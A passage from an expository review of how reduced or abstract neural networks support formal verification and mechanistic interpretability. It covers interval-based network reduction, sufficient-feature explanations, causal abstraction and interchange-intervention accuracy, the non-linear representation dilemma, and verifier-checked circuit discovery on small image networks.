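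In y = h + d, the largest value of d for x in [0, 3] is 1, so the frozen network is h + 1. Its largest output is 4, and it correctly fails to confirm that y stays at or below 3. For x in [0, 1], the upper bound of d is 0, so freezing d gives the same network as deleting it. Erring in the safe direction makes the frozen network less accurate on individual inputs. Over [0, 3], for example, it gives 1 at x = 0, where the original gives 0. The usual argument for a circuit requires a neutral replacement value, whereas freezing relies on one with a known bias.

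Freezing sometimes loses less than merging. In one example from the paper, the original output is 5, merging two neurons raises it to 15, and freezing one of them raises it only to 7. Liu and colleagues' algorithm estimates the loss from each operation and picks the one that loses less. It also has to undo the operations in a suitable order, because some depend on others and undoing them in an arbitrary order can destroy the guarantee. The researchers report that their tool was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the earlier merging method.

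### Intervals in place of exact values

The constructions so far depend on ReLU and on sorting neurons by their effect. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) avoids both requirements by letting the abstract network output a range instead of a single number. The method computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's activation over the permitted inputs. It then groups neurons with similar bounds, removes them, and turns the next layer's bias into an interval that accounts for everything the removed neurons could have contributed.

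*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which two neurons are always 0 on the permitted inputs and a third lies between 0.09 and 0.11. Their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5, so on every permitted input their combined contribution is between −5 × 0.11 = −0.55 and −5 × 0.09 = −0.45. The abstract network drops all three neurons and adds the interval [−0.55, −0.45] to the output's bias.

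The same reasoning works layer by layer. If the abstract network's ranges contain all the true activations in one layer, replacing some of those activations with intervals that contain them keeps the next layer's true activations within that layer's ranges. Both networks start from the same input, so the original network's output is always within the abstract network's output range. The argument applies to sigmoid and tanh units as well as ReLU.

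Intervals become loose when contributions cancel. An exact merge removes the earlier duplicates with outgoing weights of 5 and −5 without introducing any error. But if their values lie between 0 and 1, the interval method gives their combined contribution the range [−5, 5], because it treats the two values as if they could vary independently. The guarantee still holds, but such a wide range can make it impossible to prove anything with the abstract network.

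Ladner and Althoff found that the reduction could still be large. On handwritten digits whose pixels could each change by up to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, their reduced networks kept an average of 5–15% of the neurons, and every test image could still be verified. An earlier method that clustered neurons kept 80–90% when it had to provide formal bounds. The trade-off between size and verification was clearer for a sigmoid network with six layers of 200 units and pixel changes of up to 0.005. A loose criterion for grouping neurons kept 24% of them, but only 69% of the images verified with the original network could be verified with the reduced ones. A stricter criterion kept 42% of the neurons, and all of those images could still be verified.

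A reduced network of this kind is valid only for inputs in the set used to compute its intervals. On other inputs, a removed neuron's value may fall outside its interval, and the reduced network's answer then guarantees nothing.

### Input features that are enough for a prediction

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses interval-valued abstract networks to find sets of input features, such as pixels, that explain individual predictions. A set is a sufficient explanation if fixing its features at their given values guarantees the same predicted class, however the other features vary within a permitted range. For an abstract network, this requires the lowest possible score of the predicted class to exceed the highest possible score of every other class.

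The paper illustrates this with a toy network that has three input features, three hidden neurons and two classes. On the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network predicts class 2. If features 2 and 3 stay at 1 while feature 1 takes any value from 0 to 1, two of the hidden neurons lie in [3, 5] and the third in [6, 7]. Passing these ranges to the outputs puts class 1 in [15, 22] and class 2 in [46, 55]. The two class ranges don't overlap, so features 2 and 3 are sufficient for the prediction.

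Merging the three hidden neurons gives them a common range of [3, 7] and adds up their outgoing weights. The sums are 4 for class 1 and 7 for class 2, which also has a bias of 10. The class 1 score now lies in [12, 28] and the class 2 score in [31, 59]. These ranges are wider than before but still do not overlap, so the abstract network confirms the explanation.

Adding the weights is safe here because they are all positive. If two neurons in [3, 7] had outgoing weights of 1 and −1, the merged weight would be 0 and the pair would seem to contribute nothing, although its true contribution could be anything from −4 to 4. The algorithm itself uses the interval biases of Ladner and Althoff, which do not have this flaw.

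The proof that sufficiency carries over to the original is short. Let t be the predicted class and S a sufficient explanation for the abstract network. Take any input z that keeps the features in S fixed and changes the others only within the permitted range. Write fⱼ(z) for the original network's score for class j, and Lⱼ(z) and Uⱼ(z) for the lower and upper ends of the abstract network's range. For every other class j,

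fₜ(z) ≥ Lₜ(z) > Uⱼ(z) ≥ fⱼ(z).

The first and last inequalities hold because the abstract range contains the original score, and the middle one holds because S is sufficient for the abstract network. The original network therefore predicts t on every such z. The paper's formal definition also accepts Lₜ(z) = Uⱼ(z), so a tie could occur.

### Why minimality needs refinement

The full set of features is always sufficient, so a useful explanation must leave some out. The paper calls an explanation minimal if removing any single feature would make it insufficient. An explanation that is minimal for the abstract network may still contain features that are unnecessary for the original network, because a smaller set can be insufficient for the abstract network simply due to that network's wide ranges.

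In the toy network, feature 3 is sufficient. But when features 1 and 2 both vary, the fully merged network gives a score range of [4, 28] for class 1 and [17, 59] for class 2. These ranges overlap, so they cannot confirm that feature 2 is unnecessary. Refinement takes the third hidden neuron out of the merged group. That neuron stays in [5, 7] while the other two range over [1, 5], so separating it narrows the score ranges to [8, 22] and [37, 55]. These no longer overlap, which confirms that feature 3 is sufficient.

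The full algorithm starts with every feature in the explanation and tries to remove them one at a time. It begins with an abstract network that has 10% of the original's neurons. If that network is enough to prove that the prediction holds without a feature, the algorithm removes the feature. Otherwise, it obtains a counterexample and runs the original network on it. If the original's prediction changes, the feature stays. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious, and the algorithm restores another 10% of the neurons and tries again. Removing a feature from the explanation lets its value vary, which enlarges the set of permitted inputs, so the algorithm has to recompute the intervals for each test.

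If the search runs to the end, it reaches the same minimal explanation as a search that uses only the original network. This assumes that the verifier can settle every query on the original network. A verifier that only encloses the possible outputs might neither prove that a feature is unnecessary nor find a counterexample. The explanation would then still be sufficient but might not be minimal.

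The size of a minimal explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to remove features, so it may not be the smallest possible. In one test on handwritten digits, explanations averaged 153 pixels when the algorithm started with the pixels that had the least influence on the output, and 231 when it went through the pixels in their plain order.

### Explanation sizes and run times

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports results for the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The sizes in the table are averages taken when the time limit expired, and the run times come from a comparison over 100 images.

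| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in an image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Time limit (s) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Explanation size, with abstraction | 204 | 308 | 231 |
| Explanation size, original network only | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Average run time, with abstraction (s) | 122 | 1,181 | 10,235 |
| Average run time, original network only (s) | 208 | 1,838 | 23,504 |

Both searches would reach the same explanations with unlimited time, so the smaller sizes reflect faster progress. Sizes varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 129 to 237 pixels for the abstraction method.

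Starting with small networks and enlarging them when necessary produced smaller explanations than using one size throughout. On MNIST, abstract networks fixed at 10% of the neurons left an average of 507 pixels in the explanation because their ranges were too wide. Those fixed at 90% left 373 because each query took longer. The best fixed size in the main results, 50%, left 286, while the method that adjusts the size left 204.

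The guarantee covers very small changes to the images. Pixels outside the explanation could change by at most 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB, and by only 0.001 for CIFAR-10, where the researchers found that the network was not very robust. So the pixels in a 204-pixel MNIST explanation might not produce the same prediction if the rest of the image were blank. Explanations also have to be larger to cover larger changes. On MNIST, raising the limit from 0.007 to 0.012 increased their average size from 59 pixels to 219.

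The paper also tested Anchors and SIS, two methods that look for sufficient features by sampling. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but at most 25% of either method's explanations were provably sufficient on any dataset. On CIFAR-10, only 3% of Anchors' explanations and none of SIS's were. An explanation fails this test if there is even one rare counterexample that the sampling missed. Anchors is designed to find explanations that hold only with high probability, so some that failed may have met that standard. They would still be unsafe to use when a guarantee must cover every permitted input.

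### Proofs that another program can check

Even when the theorem about merging is correct, the verifier's software can contain bugs, so some verifiers also output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. These proofs can become very large, and existing systems don't cover abstraction. Elboher and colleagues propose a proof in two parts. One part establishes that the abstract network satisfies the property, and the other establishes that the abstract network over-approximates the original. Together they imply that the original satisfies the property.

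For interval biases, the second part is a check at each layer that the surviving weights are unchanged and that each new interval equals the removed neurons' ranges multiplied by their outgoing weights. The checker receives both networks and does not have to choose which neurons to merge. It can use exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors.

An error in the paper's own example shows why such a check is needed. The three removed neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, but the version written for the verifier gives the output a bias between −0.05 and 0.45, the range stated elsewhere for the whole output. When all four inputs are 1, the original network outputs 0.2, but the abstract network with the wrong bias allows only outputs of at least 0.6. Since the property being verified is that the output is never negative, the error could produce a false "yes". The proposed check would reject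 this interval.

The researchers describe the proposal as work in progress and have not yet implemented or evaluated it. They expect proofs about smaller networks to be shorter, because the size of a proof depends on how many cases the verifier has to consider.

### What the reduced network explains

An abstract network can be used to prove something true about the original even if it doesn't resemble the original's computation. Merging ReLU(3x₁) with ReLU(3x₂) by taking the larger weights produces ReLU(3x₁ + 3x₂), a neuron that responds to both inputs, although each original neuron responds to only one. Anyone who read the abstract network as a description of the original would find a feature the original doesn't have.

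Interval-valued networks are easier to interpret because the surviving neurons keep their weights and the others appear only as ranges. If a property is proved for such a network, it would hold whatever values the removed neurons took within those ranges, so their exact behaviour is irrelevant to that property on the inputs the proof covers.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* suggests that users can gain further insight by watching the explanation shrink as the abstract network grows. However, a pixel that the algorithm can remove only after several refinements may be no more important to the original network than one it removed at the start. The earlier ranges may just have been too wide to prove that it could be removed.

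The networks in these studies are small. Liu and colleagues used networks with 310, 1,306 and 3,682 neurons, including inputs and outputs. The largest layer in the CIFAR-10 network from *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) has 32,768 inputs and 128 outputs, or about 4.2 million weights, and the paper acknowledges that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models. Its only language test used a classifier of medical sentences and varied the sentences' numerical representations instead of their words. In that test, abstraction reduced the time only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds, and the explanations were no smaller. The merging proofs also assume nonlinearities that act on one neuron at a time. Attention multiplies activations together, so the proofs do not directly cover transformers such as GPT-2 small.

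## Keeping the answers when internal values are changed

The reduced networks in the last section can be used to prove facts about a network's outputs even if they don't resemble its computation. An explanation of mechanism must also match that computation. For example, the procedure for GPT-2 small includes a step that drops the name that occurs twice. If the network has such a step, overwriting the step's result inside the network should change the answer as it would in the procedure. Causal abstraction uses this expectation to define soundness for queries that set internal values.

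### Two maps and one requirement

Let M again be the original network and S the simplified model. S can be a smaller network, but it can also be a short algorithm with a variable for something like "the first two objects are equal". Comparing the two takes two translations. The state map τ turns a full set of values in M into values of S's variables. The intervention map ω turns an intervention on M into an intervention on S. Geiger and colleagues count S as an exact transformation of M if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

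τ(state of M after i) = state of S after ω(i).

The equation requires that we reach the same state of the simplified model S whether we intervene on the network M, run it and simplify the result, or simplify the intervention first and then run S under it. Feeding in an input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so the requirement includes ordinary input–output queries. It also covers all of S's variables, so a wrong intermediate value violates it even when the output is right.

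Both maps may be partial, so some states and interventions in M may have no counterpart in S. The equation applies only to the interventions that ω covers, which are the query set.

### Two neurons with the same value

Take a network in which two neurons copy the input and the output averages them:

h₁ = x,  h₂ = x,  y = (h₁ + h₂)/2.

The neurons are exact duplicates, so we can merge them without changing the output for any x:

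h = x,  y = h.

The two models agree on every input, but they can disagree when we change an internal value. At x = 0, setting h₂ to 1 in the original model leaves h₁ at 0 and gives an output of 0.5. If we take h to be the merged model's version of h₂, setting h to 1 gives an output of 1.

The disagreement comes from the intervention map. Since h replaces both neurons, setting h to 1 should correspond to setting both h₁ and h₂ to 1. Both models then output 1, and they also agree for every other input and every other shared value.

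We could also let h correspond to h₁ alone and give h₂ no counterpart. When someone sets h₁, h₂ still copies x, so the simplified model needs a direct path from the input to the output, which gives y = (h + x)/2.

| Simplified model | Neurons that correspond to h | Original at x = 0, those neurons set to 1 | Simplified model at x = 0, h set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = h | h₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| y = h | h₁ and h₂ | 1 | 1 |
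| y = (h + x)/2 | h₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whether the outputs agree also depends on the state map τ. Suppose someone sets h₁ to 0 and h₂ to 2, so that the original model outputs 1. If τ sets h equal to h₁, then h = 0 and the merged model outputs 0. If τ sets h to the average of h₁ and h₂, then h = 1 and the outputs agree, as they do for every other pair of values.

Whether merging is sound therefore depends on the permitted interventions and the maps, as well as on the two models. With the right maps, the merged model is exactly sound for joint settings of h₁ and h₂, but some interventions on the original have no counterpart in it. For example, setting h₂ alone to 0 at x = 1 halves the original's output. This intervention shows how losing one duplicate affects the network, but it can't be performed on the merged model, which has no separate neuron for h₂.

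### Groups of neurons, and neurons without a counterpart

In a constructive abstraction, each variable of S has its own group of neurons in M. The groups don't overlap, and a variable's value depends only on the neurons in its group. Any remaining neurons are unused. The intervention map covers only interventions that set whole groups, so no query in the set intervenes on an unused neuron.

An unused neuron may still be important to the computation. In the last row of the table, h₂ is unused but supplies half the output. S's variables must account for the effects of the unused neurons, which still run in M, so that the values of S's variables correctly determine the next ones under every permitted intervention. The formula y = (h + x)/2 meets this requirement because it includes h₂'s contribution as a function of x, while y = h would fail.

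Ablating an unused neuron, by contrast, can change the output. If we fix h₂ at a constant c, the output becomes (h + c)/2, which matches the original only when x = c. A neuron without a counterpart can be replaced with a constant only if this leaves the rest of the computation unchanged under every permitted input and intervention.

Geiger and colleagues prove that every constructive correspondence breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They illustrate these with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

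a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  z = (a + b + c)/2.

First they drop c, which always equals x₁ + x₂ because the inputs are positive, so the output becomes z = (a + b + x₁ + x₂)/2. Then they merge a and b into one variable that holds the pair of values. Finally they reduce the pair to a single bit that records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The result is a readable algorithm that compares the two numbers and outputs the larger one.

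Geiger and colleagues present the final model as a constructive abstraction, but the last step is sound only for queries that don't intervene on the comparison. Suppose the network runs on (2, 1), but a and b are set to 5 and 0, their values on (6, 1). The network then outputs (5 + 0 + 3)/2 = 4. The same swap in the algorithm leaves the output at 2, because the first number is larger in both inputs and so the bit is the same. The outputs differ because a and b encode the size of the difference between the two numbers as well as its sign, and the network uses both.

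### When one value of the simplified model covers several different ones

This failure comes from violating the abstract invariance condition, a general rule that two low-level values may share a high-level value only if they have the same effects on the variables that S keeps. The pairs (5, 0) and (1, 0) share the high-level value "the first number is larger", but they lead to different outputs. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a medical example. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one of which raises the rate of heart disease while the other lowers it, so the effect of raising the total is ambiguous.

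Xia and Bareinboim keep such lossy maps by redefining the high-level intervention as a distribution over the low-level interventions it could stand for. In their main example, an insurance claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3 and 0.1 under plan 2. If an analyst groups plans 1 and 2 together as "cheap", the effect of giving a customer a cheap plan is ambiguous, because it depends on which plan the customer gets. It becomes definite once we say how likely each plan is.

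The answer then depends on that choice. Two companies sell the plans in equal numbers, but the first favours plan 1 and the second favours plan 2. Across both companies, the two cheap plans are equally common and the success rate is 0.5. Among the first company's cheap plans, 80% are plan 1 and the rate is 0.74. Among the second company's, the rate is 0.26. Each figure is a correct average for its own mix of plans but is wrong for either plan alone.

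A simplified model of this kind can be sound for queries about averages but not for queries about particular values. Xia and Bareinboim work mostly with real-world causal systems, and they note that the invariance condition is hard to verify when nobody has the true low-level model. Researchers do have the complete low-level model of a neural network and can set any value in it. They can look for violations by finding two states that τ maps to the same high-level state and checking whether the network continues the same way from both.

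### Stating the queries and checking each step

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, make the set of queries part of the definition of a model. A model comes with variables, components and a list of queries, each of which turns some supplied values into an answer. Let Q_M be a query to the original and Q_S the corresponding query to the simplified model. Their consistency condition is

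τ(Q_M(values)) = Q_S(τ(values)),

where the first τ translates answers and the second translates the supplied values.

They distinguish two directions in which queries can correspond. A downward abstraction starts from a general question about S and assigns it a question about M. For the duplicate neurons, "what is y, given x and whatever value someone gives to h?" becomes "what is y, given x and whatever values someone gives to h₁ and h₂?" An upward abstraction starts from specific interventions on M, such as "set both neurons to 1", and assigns each a specific intervention on S. Several interventions on M can correspond to the same intervention on S. If τ averages the two neurons, setting them to 0 and 2 corresponds to setting h to 1, just as setting both to 1 does.

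Lorenz and Tull argue that common definitions of causal abstraction, which usually take the upward form, are fundamentally statements about general questions. The downward form has a practical advantage for judging an explanation because it requires a corresponding question about M for every question on S's list, so nobody can quietly leave out the interventions on which the models disagree.

They also define a stronger relation, component-level abstraction, which requires agreement for each step of the computation as well as for each query. Suppose a network computes s = f₁(x) and then y = f₂(s), and the explanation has the steps g₁ and g₂. If the first steps match, τ(f₁(x)) = g₁(x) for every x. If the second steps match, f₂(s) = g₂(τ(s)) for every s. Substituting one into the other gives

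f₂(f₁(x)) = g₂(τ(f₁(x))) = g₂(g₁(x)),

so matching steps guarantee matching outputs. The reverse is false, because two errors can cancel. For example, one model might add 1 and then subtract 1, while the other adds 2 and then subtracts 2. If τ leaves the middle value as it is, neither step matches although every output does.

"An axiomatic approach to validating mechanistic interpretations" lists such conditions separately. Each step of the explanation has to match the network's step individually. The explanation also has to match after every partial run from the input up to some step. And if we replace a step of the network with the explanation's version, translated back into activations, the final output has to stay the same. The first condition implies the other two if the match is exact at every state, but not if small errors are allowed, because later steps can amplify them. For example,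 if the first step is off by 0.01 and the second multiplies differences by 10, the output is off by 0.1 even when the second step matches perfectly.

### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Most researchers cannot check every intervention, so they sample interchange interventions. Each test copies a value from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, once in the network and once in the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of these tests in which the two outputs match.

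Geiger and colleagues demonstrate it on a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm computes whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and whether those two results are the same. On the base input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". On the source input square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, the first pair doesn't match. Writing that result into the base run changes the algorithm's answer to "true", because now neither pair counts as a match. A network that follows the algorithm should also change its answer to "true" when the neurons that represent the first pair's result are given their values from the source input.

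They built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, and report that the network agreed with the algorithm throughout. Three shapes give 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Replacing one intermediate result with its value from another input gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source, and replacing both results from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441. For a task this small, it is possible to check every combination, which establishes soundness for all interventions of this kind.

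The values in such tests always come from real runs, so the researcher needs to define the state map only for values that some input produces. Running the network and the algorithm on the same input shows which high-level value corresponds to which activations. If two inputs produce identical activations in a group of neurons but different values of the high-level variable, no state map can match that group to the variable, and the proposed correspondence is false.

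On larger tasks, the accuracy is an average over a sample of base and source inputs, and its meaning depends on how researchers pair them. Suppose each of the four shapes is equally likely to be any of the three. A pair of shapes is then equal with probability 1/3, so the first-pair result differs between a random base and a random source with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In the other 5/9 of tests, the swap should not change the answer. A network that solves the task would therefore score about 56% even if the chosen neurons had no effect.

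Geiger and colleagues treat interchange-intervention accuracy as one case of a general measure with three choices: how to compare two states, how often each intervention occurs, and how to summarise the results. The usual summary is an average, which can obscure a few serious failures. Other researchers have proposed taking the largest distance instead, which comes closer to soundness with a fixed tolerance. The margin certificate described earlier guarantees only a minimum average agreement.

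### What an ablation test establishes

Geiger and colleagues also express circuit studies in this language, using a simplified model with three variables: the input X, the output Y, and a switch Z. When Z = 0, Y is the full network's output, and when Z = 1, Y is the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to preserve. Setting Z to 1 corresponds to replacing all the discarded connections in the network with fixed values. The three-variable model is an exact transformation of the network if and only if the circuit still shows the behaviour after this replacement.

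Written this way, the claim is much weaker than the explanations that usually accompany circuits. The query set contains the inputs and one internal intervention, the ablation itself. No query sets the value of a retained component, and the simplified model has no variable for what any component represents. An ablation test on GPT-2 small can support the claim that 26 heads are enough for the task, but the claim that certain heads find the repeated name requires interventions on those heads and a variable for the name. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about ablations that try to erase a concept from a network, which can show whether the network uses the concept but not how.

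A test called causal scrubbing goes further, because it also replaces values inside the circuit. It takes the new values from inputs that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent, so the behaviour should not change. But Geiger and colleagues point out that it uses the explanation only to choose those inputs, and never intervenes on the explanation to predict a changed answer. They therefore describe it with the same three-variable model.

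### Maps that contain the answers

So far each variable has corresponded to whole neurons. But trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, and one neuron can help encode several variables. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, two neurons encode two bits along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Swapping one neuron's value therefore affects both bits. To change only one bit, we have to rotate the activations into the tilted axes, swap one coordinate there and rotate back. A method called distributed alignment search trains such a rotation to make the network's responses match the algorithm's.

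A rotation is a linear map. The definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible map, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the definition almost empty. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, given five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and for digital images.
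2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. From every layer, each possible answer is reachable by some setting of the activations.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The theorem concerns interchange interventions, the kind that researchers normally use.

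A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ. One algorithm copies the first bit into a variable v and outputs 1 if v differs from the second bit. Another sets v to 1 only if both bits are 1, and outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1 and v is 0. Both give the right answer on all four inputs, but they can disagree when an intervention replaces v with its value from another input. If the base input is 01 and v is taken from the input 10, the first algorithm sets v to 1 and outputs 0, while the second sets v to 0 and outputs 1.

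We now choose a map that turns the network's activations into two coordinates, each of which identifies the whole input. Such a map exists because the inputs are countable and every layer gives different inputs different activations. The first coordinate represents v, which we can work out from the input under either algorithm. Swapping that coordinate gives the combination (10, 01), which no input produces. To continue the run, we have to map this combination back to activations, and we are free to choose which ones. We pick activations from which the network outputs 0 to support the first algorithm, or 1 to support the second. The third assumption guarantees that both kinds exist, and the proof shows that there are always enough of them for the map to stay reversible.

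The network does respond to the swap in either case, but the difference between the two algorithms comes entirely from the map, which works as a table of the answers each algorithm requires. A perfect score therefore gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to the other.

### What the experiments found

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, since the map depends on complete information about the network's states. So they also tested whether training can find such maps. They compared the identity map, which uses individual neurons, with linear maps and with non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks of adjustable complexity.

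The first task was a version of the equality task with vectors in place of shapes. The network had three layers and was more than 99% accurate. With non-linear maps, its match with the natural algorithm was close to perfect in every layer. With linear maps, the accuracy of the match dropped sharply in the third layer, so a researcher using only those might conclude that the network had finished comparing the pairs by then and no longer kept the separate results. But the most complex non-linear map also scored above 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

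The result was more striking for the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to pick the answer. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, and could also align the algorithm with the small trained models that fail at the task.

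The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the first step, so its score gave no information about the model's ability. Maps with one or two layers succeeded only later in training. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability and came close to perfect only for the fully trained model.

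These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But one algorithm for the equality task, which starts by copying the first vector, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for it, because the vector seems to be recoverable from the activations. The learned map for the name task also scored poorly on the test set when the training and test sentences used different names, because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for sentence structure.

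### Fixing the map in advance

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction requires researchers to make an assumption about how networks encode information before they search for a map. If they have reason to think a network encodes the relevant variables linearly, they can restrict the search to linear maps, and the theorem no longer applies. Otherwise they face what the paper calls the non-linear representation dilemma, in which a simple map may miss a variable that the network uses, and a complex one may create the match by itself.

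Geiger and colleagues are wary of building linearity into the theory, citing non-linear encodings that other researchers found in recurrent networks. They would rather let researchers propose any division of a network into features and treat it as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. But a hypothesis with an unrestricted map is hard to refute with interchange interventions alone, since an eight-layer map that fits an untrained network perfectly would presumably have fitted almost anything.

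If the same kind of map scores as well on a randomly initialised network, the score reveals little about what training produced. Testing on names absent from the map's training data can expose a map that memorised its examples. Reporting scores for maps of increasing complexity shows how much of the match depends on the map. Earlier research on probes, which are small models trained to read a variable out of a network's activations, produced similar proposals, but Sutter and colleagues say that researchers never settled how complex a probe should be. Based on their own results, they lean towards linear maps for the name task, but they say they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

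Circuits made of whole neurons or attention heads use the identity map, the most restrictive option. The theorem isn't a problem for them because there is no map to train, although several algorithms or circuits may still pass the same test. In the equality task, however, the identity map generally gave the worst scores, even though the network solved the task almost perfectly. A poor score may mean that the proposed algorithm is wrong or that individual neurons are the wrong units for its variables, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

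## Circuits proved to match over whole regions of inputs

An interchange test checks one pair of inputs at a time, and a faithfulness score averages over a sample, so neither rules out disagreement on untested inputs. For small image networks, Hadad and colleagues address this with a search that discards a component only after a verifier has proved that the circuit's outputs stay close to the network's throughout a region of inputs. This proof limits the error in both directions, whereas verification by reduced networks, described earlier, lets the smaller network err in one safe direction.

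### Changing the input or the replacement values

A circuit's output depends on its input and on the values that replace the discarded components. Let M(x) be the network's output on x, and let C(x; a) be the circuit's output when the discarded components hold the values a. Hadad and colleagues define one guarantee for when the input varies and another for when the replacement values vary.

A circuit is input-robust if a single fixed choice of a works throughout a region Z:

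|C(z; a) − M(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

In the experiments, a is zero, and Z contains every image that is within ε of one of a few example images at every pixel.

A circuit is patching-robust if its output on an example x stays correct when the replacement values vary. Let a(z) be the activations that the discarded components take when the full network runs on z. The requirement is

|C(x; a(z)) − M(x)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

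All the replacement values come from the same input z, so the verifier covers only combinations that some input in the region produces. In effect, it checks an interchange intervention on all the discarded components at once, for each of infinitely many source inputs.

A circuit can have either property without the other. Suppose a discarded neuron outputs 1 on every input and adds that 1 to the network's answer. With a replacement value of 0, the circuit is wrong by 1 everywhere, so it is not input-robust for δ = 0.5. But it is patching-robust with zero error, because every value copied from another input is also 1.

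### Joining network and circuit

Verifiers normally check a property of one network, but this comparison involves two. Hadad and colleagues therefore use what they call a siamese encoding, which places the network and the circuit side by side in one larger network with a shared input. The larger network returns the outputs of both, and the verifier tries to prove that corresponding outputs never differ by more than δ.

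The shared input matters because separate bounds on the two models can be too loose to be useful. In the earlier example y = h + d, with x between 0 and 1, the network's output ranges from 0 to 1, and so does the output of the circuit without d. From these ranges alone, the two could differ by as much as 1. In the joined network, the difference is (h + d) − h = d, which is 0 for every x in this range. If x can go up to 3, d can reach 1, and for δ = 0.1 the verifier can return x = 3 as a counterexample.

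The check for patching robustness gives the joined network two inputs, x and z. The circuit runs on x. A copy of the full network runs on z, and extra connections carry its activations into the circuit's discarded positions. Checking both guarantees together takes three branches. The network and the circuit run on the same input z, while another copy of the network runs on a separate input z′ and supplies the replacement values.

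The search resembles ACDC, but it removes a component only if the verifier proves that the match holds without it. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 45 seconds for each query.

### Circuits chosen by sampling

Hadad and colleagues compared this search with one that removed components in the same way but checked the error only on the example images, usually three from one class. They then ran the verifier on the final circuits from both searches. Besides the three image datasets introduced earlier, they used TaxiNet, in which a network estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a picture of the runway.

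| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the network | 34 neurons | 72 filters | 48 filters | 8 filters |
| Largest pixel change, ε | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Tolerance, δ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.92 |
| Circuit size, sampling | 12.6 | 16.5 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Circuit size, verified | 15.8 | 19.2 | 29.6 | 6.8 |
| Input-robust, sampling | 19.2% | 46.5% | 27.6% | 9.5% |
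| Input-robust, verified | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time, sampling (s) | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Time, verified (s) | 612 | 2,971 | 991 | 180 |

The verified circuits reach 100% by construction. They had 2% to 26% more components than the sampled ones, and on MNIST the search took about 2,000 times as long. The percentages leave out the 1–5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time on the sampled circuit. On MNIST, a verified circuit had an average of 4.1 neurons that were missing from its sampled counterpart, while only 0.8 of the counterpart's neurons were missing from the verified circuit. So the sampling search mostly found neurons that the proof also needed, but it found too few of them.

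Some of the failures may be slight. Both searches keep removing components while the error stays within δ, so a sampled circuit can finish with an error of 1.99 when the limit is 2. A tiny change to the image can then push the error over the limit. The percentages measure how often the error exceeds δ somewhere in the region, but not by how much.

For the three classification tasks, the comparison covers only the correct class's score, so a circuit could match it perfectly and still score a wrong class higher. Hadad and colleagues tried two other comparisons on MNIST. The first required the correct class to stay ahead of the original runner-up by at least half the original margin. 73% of the sampled circuits were robust, with an average of 5.2 neurons, while the verified circuits averaged 12.0. The second allowed each class score to change by at most 4. Only 6% of the sampled circuits met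 this limit throughout the region, and the verified circuits kept an average of 28.1 of the 34 neurons.

Fewer components can also be discarded when the region is larger. When MNIST pixels could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the verified circuits kept 28.8 neurons on average. For TaxiNet, doubling the permitted change to 0.01 left 7.9 of the 8 filters. A proof over a wide region may therefore be possible only for a circuit that contains nearly the whole network, and such a circuit explains very little.

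### Replacement values from nearby images

To assess patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared the verified search with searches that set discarded components to zero or to their average values over 100 training images. They then tested every circuit using replacement values from all images in a neighbourhood of the example.

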